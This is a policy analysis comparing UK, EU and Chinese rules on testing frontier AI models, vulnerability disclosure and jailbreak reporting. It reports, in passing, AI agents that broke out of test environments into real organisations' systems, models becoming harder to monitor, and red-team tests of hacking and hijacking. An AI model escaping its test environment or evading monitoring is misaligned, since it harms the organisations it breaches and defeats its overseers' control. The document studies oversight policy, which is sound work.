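In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), Clifford urged ministers to keep funding and expanding the AI Safety Institute (AISI), as it was then called. He noted that it was the first such institute to evaluate frontier models before release. He also wanted the government to explain quickly how it would regulate those models, and to ensure that any regulation preserved the "capability, trust and collaboration" AISI had built.

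AISI relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily, and a company that feels forced to cooperate may share only what the law requires. Anthropic gave British and American testers unprotected models and its safeguards' internal scores, access that would be hard to specify in a statute. But relying on goodwill is little help when a developer refuses. In his chapter on regulation, safety and assurance, Clifford made no recommendation on how outsiders should report flaws.

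Ministers accepted recommendation 23 the same day. In its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the UK government promised to consult on a law to deal with "critical risks" from the next generation of the most powerful models. It also said it intended to make AISI a statutory body, meaning one that Parliament has established in law. The response gave spring 2025 as the date for both.

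A year later, the government reported that it had met 38 of the 50 commitments. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress update, puts AISI's funding from the 2025 spending review at £240 million. AISI had grown considerably, with more than 100 researchers, and had tested 30 frontier models. Its legal position had apparently not changed, as the update does not mention the promised law or AISI's statutory status.

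### AISI's agreements and tests

AISI gets models through voluntary agreements with the major developers. The Indian Express says these agreements give the institute access before deployment, so that it can assess a model's capabilities and risks and contribute to international safety standards. CAISI has similar arrangements in the United States.

The institute focuses on the most severe risks, including AI systems that could help with cyberattacks or act on their own and evade human oversight. It also tests how well safeguards work, and has tested Anthropic's classifiers.

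In 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that prompted much of the US order on frontier models, on a simulated 32-step network attack. An intruder in a company's network has to complete a series of tasks, and a failure at any point can end the attack. A long test measures this ability, which short hacking puzzles miss because solving one may take only one good idea.

If a model completed each step 95% of the time, and the steps were independent, it would finish all 32 with probability 0.95³², or about 19%. At 99% per step, it would finish about 72% of the time. A small improvement in reliability can therefore turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, so it is useful to record how far a model gets as well as whether it finishes.

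These figures are only an illustration, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model may be able to retry failed steps. A simulated network may lack the alarms and security staff that would interrupt a real intruder, so success in a simulation is good evidence of skill but weaker evidence that the same attack would work on a well-defended company.

### A code for securing AI systems

The UK government addressed attacks on AI systems themselves in a separate document, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). It appeared on 31 January, less than three weeks after the action plan. The code covers AI systems in general, so its scope includes a small firm with a customer service chatbot as well as a frontier developer. It excludes academics who build systems only for research, and companies that sell models or components but do not develop or deploy them.

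The code has 13 principles, each divided into numbered provisions. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, but the whole code is voluntary. The table lists the main provisions on testing and disclosure. An operator is an organisation that deploys an AI system in its own infrastructure or for a customer.

| Provision | Who | What they do | Force within the code |
|---|---|---|---|
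| 3.2 | Developers and operators | Pass on warnings about AI security threats that the developer cannot resolve | Requirement |
| 6.4 | Developers and operators | Implement and publish a "clear and accessible" vulnerability disclosure policy | Requirement |
| 9.1 | Developers | Make sure that all released models, applications and systems have been through security testing | Requirement |
| 9.2 | Operators | Test a system before deploying it, with the developer's support | Requirement |
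| 9.2.1 | Developers and operators | Use independent security testers with relevant technical skills | Recommendation |
| 9.3 | Developers | Share test findings with operators | Recommendation |
| 9.4 and 9.4.1 | Developers | Check that outputs don't let others work out private details of the model or gain unintended influence over the system | Recommendation |
| 11.2 | Developers | Treat a major update as a new version and test it again | Recommendation |

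HackerOne, which sells independent testing, slightly overstated what the code requires. In *The UK's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, Booth and Woolslayer describe a "requirement for independent security validation", but the code only recommends outside testers. A developer can comply with provision 9.1 by testing with its own staff and does not have to send the results to the government.

The disclosure provision is firmer but very short. It sets no deadline for answering a report or fixing a flaw and does not mention a safe harbour. A company could publish a policy that excludes jailbreaks, as OpenAI's bounty does, and still argue that it complied.

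Provision 3.2 may be the most useful one for dealing with prompt injection, which may never be completely fixed. Under the code, a developer would have to warn operators, and the operators would then have to warn their users.

### From voluntary code to international standard

The government always meant the code to be a first step. Its May 2024 consultation paper, *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*, proposed using the code as the basis for a global standard at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). Officials chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, its standards are free, and it usually works fast. They hoped that buyers would use the standard to judge products and that certification firms would test against it.

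The government originally planned to submit the text in September 2024, but had not done so when it published the final code in January 2025. The UK government (2025) said then that it would submit the code to ETSI's Securing AI Committee, and would later update the British code and its accompanying guide to match the finished standard.

An ETSI standard does not automatically bind anyone either, although a customer can write one into a contract. British policy on internet-connected devices suggests how a voluntary code might eventually become law. The government published a code for those products in 2018 and later built on it with enforceable security requirements in the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act. It has not promised to do the same with the AI code.

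### What the consultation changed

The effect of responses is easier to trace for this code than for the American action plan, because the UK government published a draft first and then explained its changes provision by provision. The *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) covers 123 responses, about two-thirds of them from organisations. It groups comments by theme without naming the respondents, so readers can see which arguments succeeded but usually not who made them.

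| Request from respondents | Result |
|---|---|
| Less prescriptive rules on testing | Four draft provisions became two shorter ones |
| Evaluation of model outputs | Provisions 9.4 and 9.4.1 added |
| Stronger planning for incidents | Developers and operators must create, test and maintain incident and recovery plans |
| More help with putting the code into practice | A separate implementation guide |
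| Coverage of what happens when a model is retired | A new principle on disposing of data and models |
| Rules on ethics, bias and safety | Refused as outside the code's scope |
| Making the requirements mandatory | Refused |

The cut to the testing provisions probably matters most. Some respondents thought the draft was too detailed, and the government also considered the lack of an agreed international framework for red teaming. The lack of a framework is a fair reason not to prescribe one method for every company. But the cut left the code with very little on what counts as an adequate test, even though 88% of those who answered the question had supported a principle on testing.

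Officials also removed fixed time periods from the section on staff training. In the draft, organisations had to review their AI security awareness material at least every six months. In the final version, they have to review it "regularly", which is more flexible but harder to check.

The government renumbered the disclosure provision, which was 6.3 in the draft, but otherwise hardly changed it. HackerOne's *Aligning Global Standards* lists disclosure processes, rigorous testing and AI red teaming among the things the company emphasised in its submission. Its support may have helped to keep the disclosure provision, but the provision was in the draft before HackerOne commented. The company got less on red teaming. Booth and Woolslayer found the detail they wanted mostly in the implementation guide, which advises on how to follow the code.

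The government defended the voluntary approach by noting that 80% of the 116 people and organisations who answered a question about its plan for a code followed by a standard agreed with it. This is weaker evidence against a law than it seems, because someone could like the plan and still want binding rules later. A few respondents did ask for binding rules in the future.

Cost is a better argument for caution. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about cost, 62% expected the code to affect them financially or in other ways, though very few gave figures. Some also worried about finding people with the right skills. The government replied that a successful attack would cost more than good security, but it gave no figures for either.

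### Reports of ways around safeguards

The code leaves open whether a company should accept reports of jailbreaks. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) address this in separate advice. According to Professional Security, they suggest principles for programmes in which companies accept reports of ways around a model's safeguards, and for programmes in which companies also pay for those reports. The two bodies started from the NCSC's existing toolkit for ordinary vulnerability disclosure and drew on AISI's experience of testing safeguards and helping to judge a public red-teaming contest.

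The advice does not oblige a developer to open either kind of programme.

HackerOne asked for more in February 2026, when the technology department, AISI and the NCSC requested information on secure AI infrastructure. HackerOne's *Secure AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends four things:

- red teaming by independent researchers, before deployment and continuously afterwards;
- disclosure programmes at companies that develop or deploy AI;
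- bug bounties that also reward reports of discrimination and other harmful behaviour;
- protection for researchers who act in good faith.

The company argued that a single test soon goes out of date because developers keep adjusting models and connecting them to new tools. It wanted red teams to examine the whole product, including those connections. CAISI's combined attack on ChatGPT Agent supports that approach.

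For the fourth item, HackerOne offered its own AI safe harbour as a model for governments. It asked the UK to promote such protections for research that stays within a programme's rules. It did not ask for a change to the law, so researchers would still depend on each company's promise. The submission otherwise repeats much of what HackerOne had told the White House.

### The access dispute of September and October 2026

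In September 2026 AISI's access to American models became uncertain. The Indian Express reports that, in a letter published that month, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. AISI therefore did not have the model, but it is unclear whether Anthropic made that decision alone or at the US government's request.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Politico's sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had reportedly helped stop CAISI's public reports in June. A senior US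 official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

Infosecurity Magazine later wrote that the Trump administration had "blocked" access for testing bodies outside the United States. The other accounts describe a request to wait for a US review, and British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI may have found the request hard to refuse after the administration used export controls against Anthropic in June.

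The US position has some logic, because Executive Order 14409 provides for the government to see a powerful model before "other trusted partners" do, and a foreign testing body might count as one. But the order's review is voluntary, and its text gives officials no power to stop a developer from sharing a model with an ally.

Waiting also has drawbacks. AISI had apparently missed its chance to test the September models before the companies released them. It could presumably use the public versions, but only with their safeguards on. If British testers have to wait for American ones, developers lose the help of a second, better-funded team that has found flaws in their models. Outsiders may also learn less, because CAISI's public reports have been halted.

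The dispute also shows a problem with Google's "test once" proposal. A government that gave up its own testing would have to trust the US to share its results, even those that American officials considered sensitive.

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name the others. The reports in September had concerned Anthropic and OpenAI, so his announcement does not show that AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or any of the models launched on 22 September. Narayan was confident that talks with the United States had secured future access, but said a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

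Making AISI a statutory body would not by itself solve this. Parliament would also have to give it the power to demand models, perhaps as a condition of selling them in Britain. Britain might then require an American developer to hand over a model while the US government wanted the developer to wait.

### The measures of October 2026

In the same speech, at Imperial College London, Narayan announced a search for software flaws in the government's own systems. He and two other ministers would lead the "urgent use" of frontier models to find weaknesses before attackers did. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre had already tried this in a series of internal hackathons. According to Infosecurity Magazine, participants used frontier AI to find more than 400 flaws in public sector software, which the government then patched.

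The British task is easier than that of the US clearinghouse Gold Eagle in one respect, because a government can tell its own departments to install a fix. But if the flaw is in a commercial product, officials still need the supplier to write the patch.

Narayan also said that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. The figure would be more informative if the government broke it down by severity, because easy fixes can lower an average even when serious weaknesses remain unfixed for much longer.

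A second group of measures concerned accidents with AI agents. Several frontier models had broken into organisations' real systems during tests that year. AISI, the NCSC and the department responsible for cyber policy would work out how to contain and respond to such incidents. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, would lead a wider programme to strengthen defences against cyberattacks, including those that use AI. Narayan promised a National Cyber Action Plan "soon".

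The government also proposed to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament. The amendments would deal with AI-powered attacks and "loss-of-control" risks, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' control. Narayan said they would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and make sure someone could properly review serious cases. Unlike the AI code, an Act of Parliament could make reporting compulsory.

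Industry reactions were mixed. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks welcomed the attention to incident reporting but warned against "heavy-handed regulation". Richard Wainwright of the identity software company Okta wanted the government to consider kill switches as well.

Neal Swaelens, chief executive of Manifold Security, said the value of mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and how the law defined "frontier" and "incident". He also argued that companies would need to monitor their agents, because they can't report incidents they haven't noticed. He gave the example of an OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal, an incident that took months to come to light.

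Including near misses would cover some cases that an ordinary incident law would leave out, such as an agent that tries and fails to leave its test environment. Unless the amendments also cover flaws that nobody has yet exploited, reporting them will still depend on companies' own disclosure policies.

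## The European Union

The European Union has legally required developers of the most powerful AI models to test them since 2 August 2025, whereas Britain relies on voluntary agreements and a voluntary code. The requirement comes from the AI Act, which entered into force a year earlier. The EU's two action plans on AI have added money, guidance and public facilities, but no obligations for developers.

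### The AI Continent Action Plan

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them, published its main AI plan, the *AI Continent Action Plan*, on 9 April 2025. It covers computing power, data, the use of AI in industry, skills, and simpler compliance with the AI Act. Its best-known proposal is for up to five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors.

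"Testing" in this plan mostly means product trials. A company can take an AI tool for farming or healthcare to a Testing and Experimentation Facility to see whether it works in realistic conditions. None of the plan's actions deals with red teaming, weaknesses in AI models or the people who report them.

This omission is less revealing than the gaps in the American plan, because the EU already had a law on the subject, the AI Act. The Commission wrote that it should gain experience with the Act before considering new legislation. No federal law required American developers to test frontier models, though someone who compared only the two action plans might conclude that the US government cared more about such testing.

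### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's revoked order. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so a small model that proved very good at hacking could still be covered. The rules apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

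The company must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and document the tests;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

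The first duty can cover both kinds of security testing, since a model's ability to hack and its vulnerability to hijacking can each create a systemic risk. But the company does not need the Commission's approval to release a model, and Article 55 does not require outside testing.

The incident duty covers only serious incidents, which the Act defines as those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Even a very dangerous flaw does not qualify if nobody has exploited it.

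### The Code of Practice and who signed it

Article 55 leaves open how much testing is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in final form on 10 July 2025, supplies most of the detail. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Other companies must show compliance in some other way.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. AI for Less Suffering, a website that quotes the Commission's list, adds Cohere, IBM and Microsoft. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

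The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models covered by Article 55. Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; hacking; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks and give the AI Office a report on each model.

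### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

Under Appendix 3.5 of the chapter, signatories must test a model themselves and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, summarises the two exceptions. A company can skip outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe" to one with proven compliance, or if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

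The first exception saves work when a developer releases a slightly changed version of an existing model. But it depends partly on how the two models compare on benchmarks, and the 2026 red-teaming contest showed that a model's ability is a poor guide to how easily an outsider could hijack it. Under the Code, the exception also depends on whether the models differ in ways that could raise the risk, but the developer is the first to judge this.

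To use the second exception, a company must have started looking for evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. The rule is reasonable for a field with few evaluators, but it gives companies little reason to help the field grow.

The Code also covers research after a model's release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and to versions with fewer safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. They may not respond to the research with "legal or technical retaliation", which would include both lawsuits and account bans. In return, evaluators must not:

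- deliberately disrupt the service;
- misuse confidential user data;
- use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public;
- use their findings to threaten anyone.

They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot hold up publication for more than 30 business days.

This is close to the safe harbour that American researchers had been asking for. But each company selects evaluators using its own published criteria, so an amateur who finds a jailbreak has no clear protection if the company has not accepted them as an evaluator. The promise also covers only research into systemic risks, and a prosecutor could still bring charges.

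### How the Code changed during drafting

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), they published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 before the final version. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made outside assessment one of its 16 safety and security commitments. The final safety and security chapter has only ten commitments. It still requires outside evaluation, but less prominently, in Appendix 3.5 and in a measure on monitoring models after release.

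HackerOne had asked for the EU's general-purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice to include red teaming, vulnerability disclosure and bug bounties. Booth and Woolslayer, two of HackerOne's policy staff, write in *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* that the final code reflects many of the company's recommendations. The code's security appendix does mention red teaming, a secure channel for outsiders' reports and bug bounties. These are mainly ways to check that nobody can steal a model or break into the systems around it, and they would not necessarily lead a company to accept reports of jailbreaks. Other respondents could have asked for the same standard practices, so the match is weak evidence that they were included because of HackerOne.

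The case that researchers influenced the prohibition on retaliation is stronger. The prohibition covers both lawsuits and account bans, as Longpre and colleagues had proposed in 2024. That combination was unusual enough that the drafters plausibly borrowed it, though the text alone cannot prove they did.

Other critics were more concerned with which risks developers would have to test for. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), sent to the Commission's head of technology policy in March, argued that risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy were the core of what the Act required developers to assess. Under the final Code, signatories are to consider such risks when they look for systemic risks beyond the four compulsory ones. A company could still decide that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk, and outside evaluators would then have no duty to test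 for it.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

A different law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers flaws in ordinary software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. They use a single online platform, which sends each report to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must also inform affected users.

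The table compares these deadlines with those for serious incidents under the AI Code. Each period normally starts when the company becomes aware of the problem.

| Event | Rule | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actively exploited vulnerability | Cyber Resilience Act | National response team and ENISA | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |
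| Severe incident affecting a product's security | Cyber Resilience Act | National response team and ENISA | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report within a month after that |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | AI Code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 5 days |
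| Death | AI Code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | AI Code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 15 days |

The Cyber Resilience Act does not require manufacturers to report a flaw that a researcher finds before any attacker uses it. Microsoft had no evidence of attacks using the 2025 Copilot flaw, so the company would not have had to report it even if these rules had applied. Researchers can report flaws voluntarily. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will also need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports.

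The Act covers AI products that are "products with digital elements", roughly hardware or software that can connect to a device or network. An AI assistant sold as a phone app would normally qualify, along with any remote processing that the manufacturer provides and the app needs. A chatbot that people use only through a website is generally a service and falls outside the Act. Free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is also outside it.

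The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough that prompt injection in a covered product could count. The final report is due after a "corrective or mitigating measure" becomes available, so the rule can also apply to a weakness that the manufacturer can reduce but not remove. But the Commission has mostly discussed prompt injection as a matter for the AI Act, so it is unclear how often manufacturers will report such attacks.

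### The cybersecurity plan of July 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model made the 2025 plan's omission of security look dated. On 7 July 2026 the European Commission published a second plan, the *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which deals directly with evaluating frontier models and repairing the flaws those models find. Bertuzzi (2026) judged in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* that the plan offered mostly recommendations.

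The Commission plans to support an EU centre of expertise for evaluating AI models in 2027, and to propose criteria for outside evaluators under the Code. Most leading organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU. A larger number of qualified European evaluators would make it harder for a developer to claim that it could not find one. These evaluators would help companies comply with the Act, but would not certify models or approve releases.

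ENISA and the Commission's research centre were also due to set up a secure testing platform by the end of 2026. Hospitals, power companies and public authorities could use it to test how well AI tools detect attacks or repair software. The Commission says this testing needs different skills and resources from testing whether a model is dangerous.

Another document, a non-binding "blueprint" for access, would advise AI companies on which European organisations should get models with advanced hacking capabilities. It should also set out what the EU would do if a company or foreign government withdrew a model, as happened with two Anthropic models in June.

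The plan gives more attention to repairs than the US order behind Gold Eagle did. ENISA would run a pilot in which companies and governments lend skilled staff or AI tools to the maintainers of important open-source projects. This could provide some of the patch writers that Gold Eagle's critics found lacking. But the pilot depends on volunteers, and sponsors may prefer to help projects they use themselves.

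The Commission also asked member states to update their policies on coordinated disclosure, because AI shortens the time attackers need to exploit a flaw. It will review whether the international standards behind those policies still work. None of the plan's nine key actions gives independent researchers legal protection.

### The Commission's new powers

Until August 2026 the Commission could see companies' models only if the companies agreed. In May, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work. Talks with Anthropic moved more slowly. CNA's *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cybersecurity model* reports that the Commission and Anthropic had met four or five times but had not yet discussed access to Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that Britain's AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos directly,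 even though Britain had no equivalent of the AI Act. Agence Europe reports that Anthropic did offer ENISA access to Mythos. It also reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the rules become enforceable a year later for models that were already on the market when the rules took effect. The AI Office can demand information, gain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce risks. The Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

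The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The other, about security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

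Nemko Digital, a compliance company, says the security questions covered protecting models from theft by people or other AI systems. The Commission also asked what access outside evaluators got, what companies did with the evaluators' recommendations, and how companies monitored models after release. The answers could show whether outside testing changes anything, which the number of tests cannot show.

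In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of binding requests. She told the German news agency dpa that several Chinese companies had also received them (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions about the incidents that summer in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident is of little use when the company does not know what its agents are doing.

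Virkkunen also said the AI Act requires very capable models to be tested by outside experts. Article 55 does not go that far. The Commission's July plan says only that the Act highlights outside evaluation "as appropriate", and the firm commitment is in the voluntary Code. The difference matters most for a company like Meta, which did not sign the Code.

In its follow-up questions, the Commission also asked where in the EU the incidents had effects and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urged the EU to use its full powers if necessary, including fines and removal from the market. The signatories also wanted the EU to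 be able to check developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend heavily on what companies declare about themselves.

KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* says the companies' replies arrived on 24 November. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

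A formal case would test how far the Act applies to work inside a laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. The companies could argue that it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission could answer that Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's development, and that the attacks hit real organisations outside the test. The companies would find it harder to claim the exemption for any model already on the market when it broke out.

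## China

Chinese law gives suppliers two days to report a vulnerability in their product to the industry ministry, even if nobody has exploited it. Suppliers must therefore report more software flaws to the government than they would under EU law. The rule dates from 2021 and was not written with AI in mind. China's main AI policy documents of 2025 call for testing and risk assessment in broad terms, and none of them directly binds AI companies.

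### Three policy documents of 2025

The State Council, China's cabinet, released its "AI Plus" guidelines on 26 August 2025. They are mostly about spreading AI through the economy. The State Council (2025) wants adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It addressed the guidelines to provincial governments and ministries, which have to carry them out.

China's other action plan, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, had come out on 26 July, three days after the American one. It calls on "all parties" to cooperate on developing and governing AI.

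The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released on 15 September, is more technical. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that it came from two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator. These were TC260, a committee that writes many of China's AI standards, and the national computer emergency response centre. Companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed.

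| Document | Testing and assessment | Information about risks and flaws | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Plus guidelines | "model capability assessment systems"; better "security assessment and filing management systems" | "risk warning, and emergency response systems" | Instructions to governments and ministries |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | "a risk testing and evaluation system for AI" | "sharing of information" about AI safety risks and threats | Non-binding appeal |
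| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | "establishing an AI safety assessment system" | Shared risk databases | Non-binding technical guidance |

The capability assessments in AI Plus are meant to help developers improve their models, so they need not test how well a model can hack. The guidelines have no item on reporting vulnerabilities. The global plan does not name anyone to run its tests or receive the shared information. It proposes platforms for countries to recognise each other's safety assessments, as part of helping developing countries. Google had suggested something similar to the White House, with the US government testing American models.

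A further plan on international cooperation followed on 17 July 2026. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists data, computing power and open-source development among the plan's eight areas.

Framework 2.0 says more about flaws, warning that a defect in an openly shared model can spread to products that other companies build on it. For example, a shop that adapts such a model for customer service might unknowingly inherit a back door. The warning is relevant to Chinese developers because they release many open models. But the framework proposes only to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread, a remedy that Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

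Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* mentions checking third-party tools for vulnerabilities during deployment and being able to restore an earlier version of a system.

The framework also covers several dangers that American and British testers look for, including loss of human control and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It recommends keeping sensitive weapons data out of training and having "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the framework's five levels of risk, which depend on how intelligent an AI system is and where and how widely people use it.

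Some of this guidance may become compulsory. Ten days after publishing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks. Within four months of the first framework's publication in 2024, TC260 had released a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States does. Geopolitechs is more cautious, noting that the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding laws since its rules on generative AI.

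### The assessment of public AI services

Those 2023 rules require a company to carry out a security assessment and register if it offers the public a generative AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), describes what to assess and took effect on 1 November 2025.

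The "T" in the standard's number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as recommended rather than mandatory. It still matters to companies because it supports the registration process, and regulators and outside evaluators can use it as a reference. CSET, which translated the standard, thought it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures were, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

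The Chinese word *anquan*, which appears in the title, means both safety and security. A Chinese "security assessment" may therefore have little to do with hacking. This one checks for 31 risks:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting people to subvert state power or promoting terrorism;
- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets;
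- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breaches of privacy;
- two failures of accuracy or reliability, mainly in sensitive services such as medicine.

None of the 31 items mentions hacking ability or help with biological weapons. A tester could classify a request for malware under "other content prohibited by laws", but the standard contains no instruction to do so.

The suggested test method also emphasizes prohibited content and discrimination. A company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least monthly. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in those two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14 risks. These minimums total 1,130 questions, about three-quarters of them on prohibited content or discrimination. The company can choose how to divide the remaining 870 or more.

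A model passes only if at least 90% of its sampled output is free of all 31 risks. The company must also have at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss politics at all.

The Chinese content test doesn't measure hacking skill or resistance to hijacking, both of which CAISI measured in its tests of DeepSeek's models. A 90% pass mark would also be far too low for a hijacking test. Every model in the 2026 red-teaming contest would have met it, yet attackers succeeded against all of them.

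The standard does contain some conventional security duties. Providers must:

- audit their code and development tools regularly, and fix any vulnerabilities;
- inspect the model for back doors and deal with any they find, for example by retraining it;
- monitor what users type, to prevent injection attacks and data theft;
- keep the systems used for training separate from those that serve users;
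- fix vulnerabilities promptly in models that run on users' own devices.

These duties cover AI vulnerabilities, including prompt injection. The standard sets a 90% pass mark for content but no comparable one for resisting injection attacks. It applies to services offered to the public, so it would not require a company to test a powerful model that only its own staff use.

The standard's listed drafting organisations include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei's cloud business, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies probably influenced the text, but it is hard to link a particular change to any of them.

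TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the forerunner of the national standard, called for a security assessment of the supply chain behind a model's hardware and software, which the October 2023 draft had not. The final national standard covers personal information and copyright in training data in much more detail than its 2024 draft did. It is unclear whether comments from companies or experts prompted either change. The British government explained the changes to its AI security code, which makes the influence of comments easier to trace.

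### The 2021 rules on software flaws

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued the rules on vulnerabilities in "network products" on 12 July 2021. Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* lists them as in force since 1 September 2021.

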